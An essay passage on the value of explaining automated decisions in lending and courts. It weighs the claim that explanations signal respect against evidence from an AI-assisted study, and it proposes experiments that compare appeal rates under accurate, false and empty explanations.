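A duty to explain can influence the people who choose a model. This effect is mentioned in the argument as probably small, which is an underestimate. American lenders must name every principal reason for a refusal. A manager who would have to send letters that read "you typed your name in capitals" has a good motive to remove that feature from the model. The duty then improves later decisions, although it doesn't change the model's calculation in any one case.

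The claim about appeals is also too broad. An applicant can understand a counterfactual about her missed payments without an expert's help. The argument is strongest against explanations that nobody can check or is accountable for.

### Is it worth something to feel respected?

Defenders of explanations can reply that feeling respected and informed is valuable in itself. Marius Claudy, one of the Dublin researchers, says an explanation signals that the court respects people's need to understand a decision that affects them. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether a machine can show respect, because the respect comes from the court, whose staff have taken the trouble to find out what happened and tell the person who lost.

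Some evidence suggests that people can accept a decision they dislike even when the outcome doesn't change. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, used an AI interviewer to collect people's personal experiences of policy questions, then displayed these beside the predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, all of whom saw decisions go against their stated preferences, using the display increased trust and perceived legitimacy. The display presented other people's experiences and didn't explain how a machine had decided, so this is only indirect evidence that explanations help people accept such decisions.

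The reply also applies only to true explanations. Someone who receives a false one may feel just as respected and give the same rating on a seven-point scale, but the court has deceived him, and he would probably feel insulted if he found out.

An experiment could test the two positions by varying both the ruling and the explanation. Half the participants would receive a sound ruling and half a ruling with an error. Within each half, some would get no explanation, some an accurate one, some a plausible but false one, and some an empty one, such as "the system considered all relevant information". The researchers would measure participants' trust, how respected they felt, and whether they appealed. They would then tell all the participants how the ruling was really made and measure again how respected they felt.

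Suppose 60% of people appeal when they get no explanation. If accurate explanations lower that rate to 40% whether the ruling is sound or faulty, and empty ones lower it almost as much, then explanations mainly serve the court's authority. If accurate explanations lower the rate to 30% for sound rulings but raise it to 75% for faulty ones, they help people contest decisions. The defenders' reply would gain support if people given accurate explanations still felt more respected after learning the truth, while those given false or empty ones did not.

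A court that already uses AI could collect better evidence from real cases. It could send a fuller explanation to a random half of the people it rules against, then compare how many in each half appeal and how many of those appeals succeed. If the fuller explanation led people to drop good and bad appeals alike, but they still valued it, the court would have to weigh that benefit against the remedies people lost by not appealing. It could reduce the loss by including the grounds and deadline for an appeal with the explanation.
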